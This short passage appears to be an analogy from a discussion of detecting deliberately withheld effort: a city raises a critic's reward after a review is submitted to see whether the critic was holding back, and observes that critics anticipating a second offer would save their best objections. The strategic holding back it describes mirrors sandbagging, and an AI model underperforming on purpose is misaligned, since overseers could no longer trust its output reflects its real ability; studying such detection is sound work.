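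The city can't rerun a human critic with different stakes, but it could raise the reward after the critic hands in the review and leave no time for further research. A critic who then produces the town's flood peaks that same afternoon probably already had them. This will probably work only once, because critics who expect a second offer will save their best objections for it.
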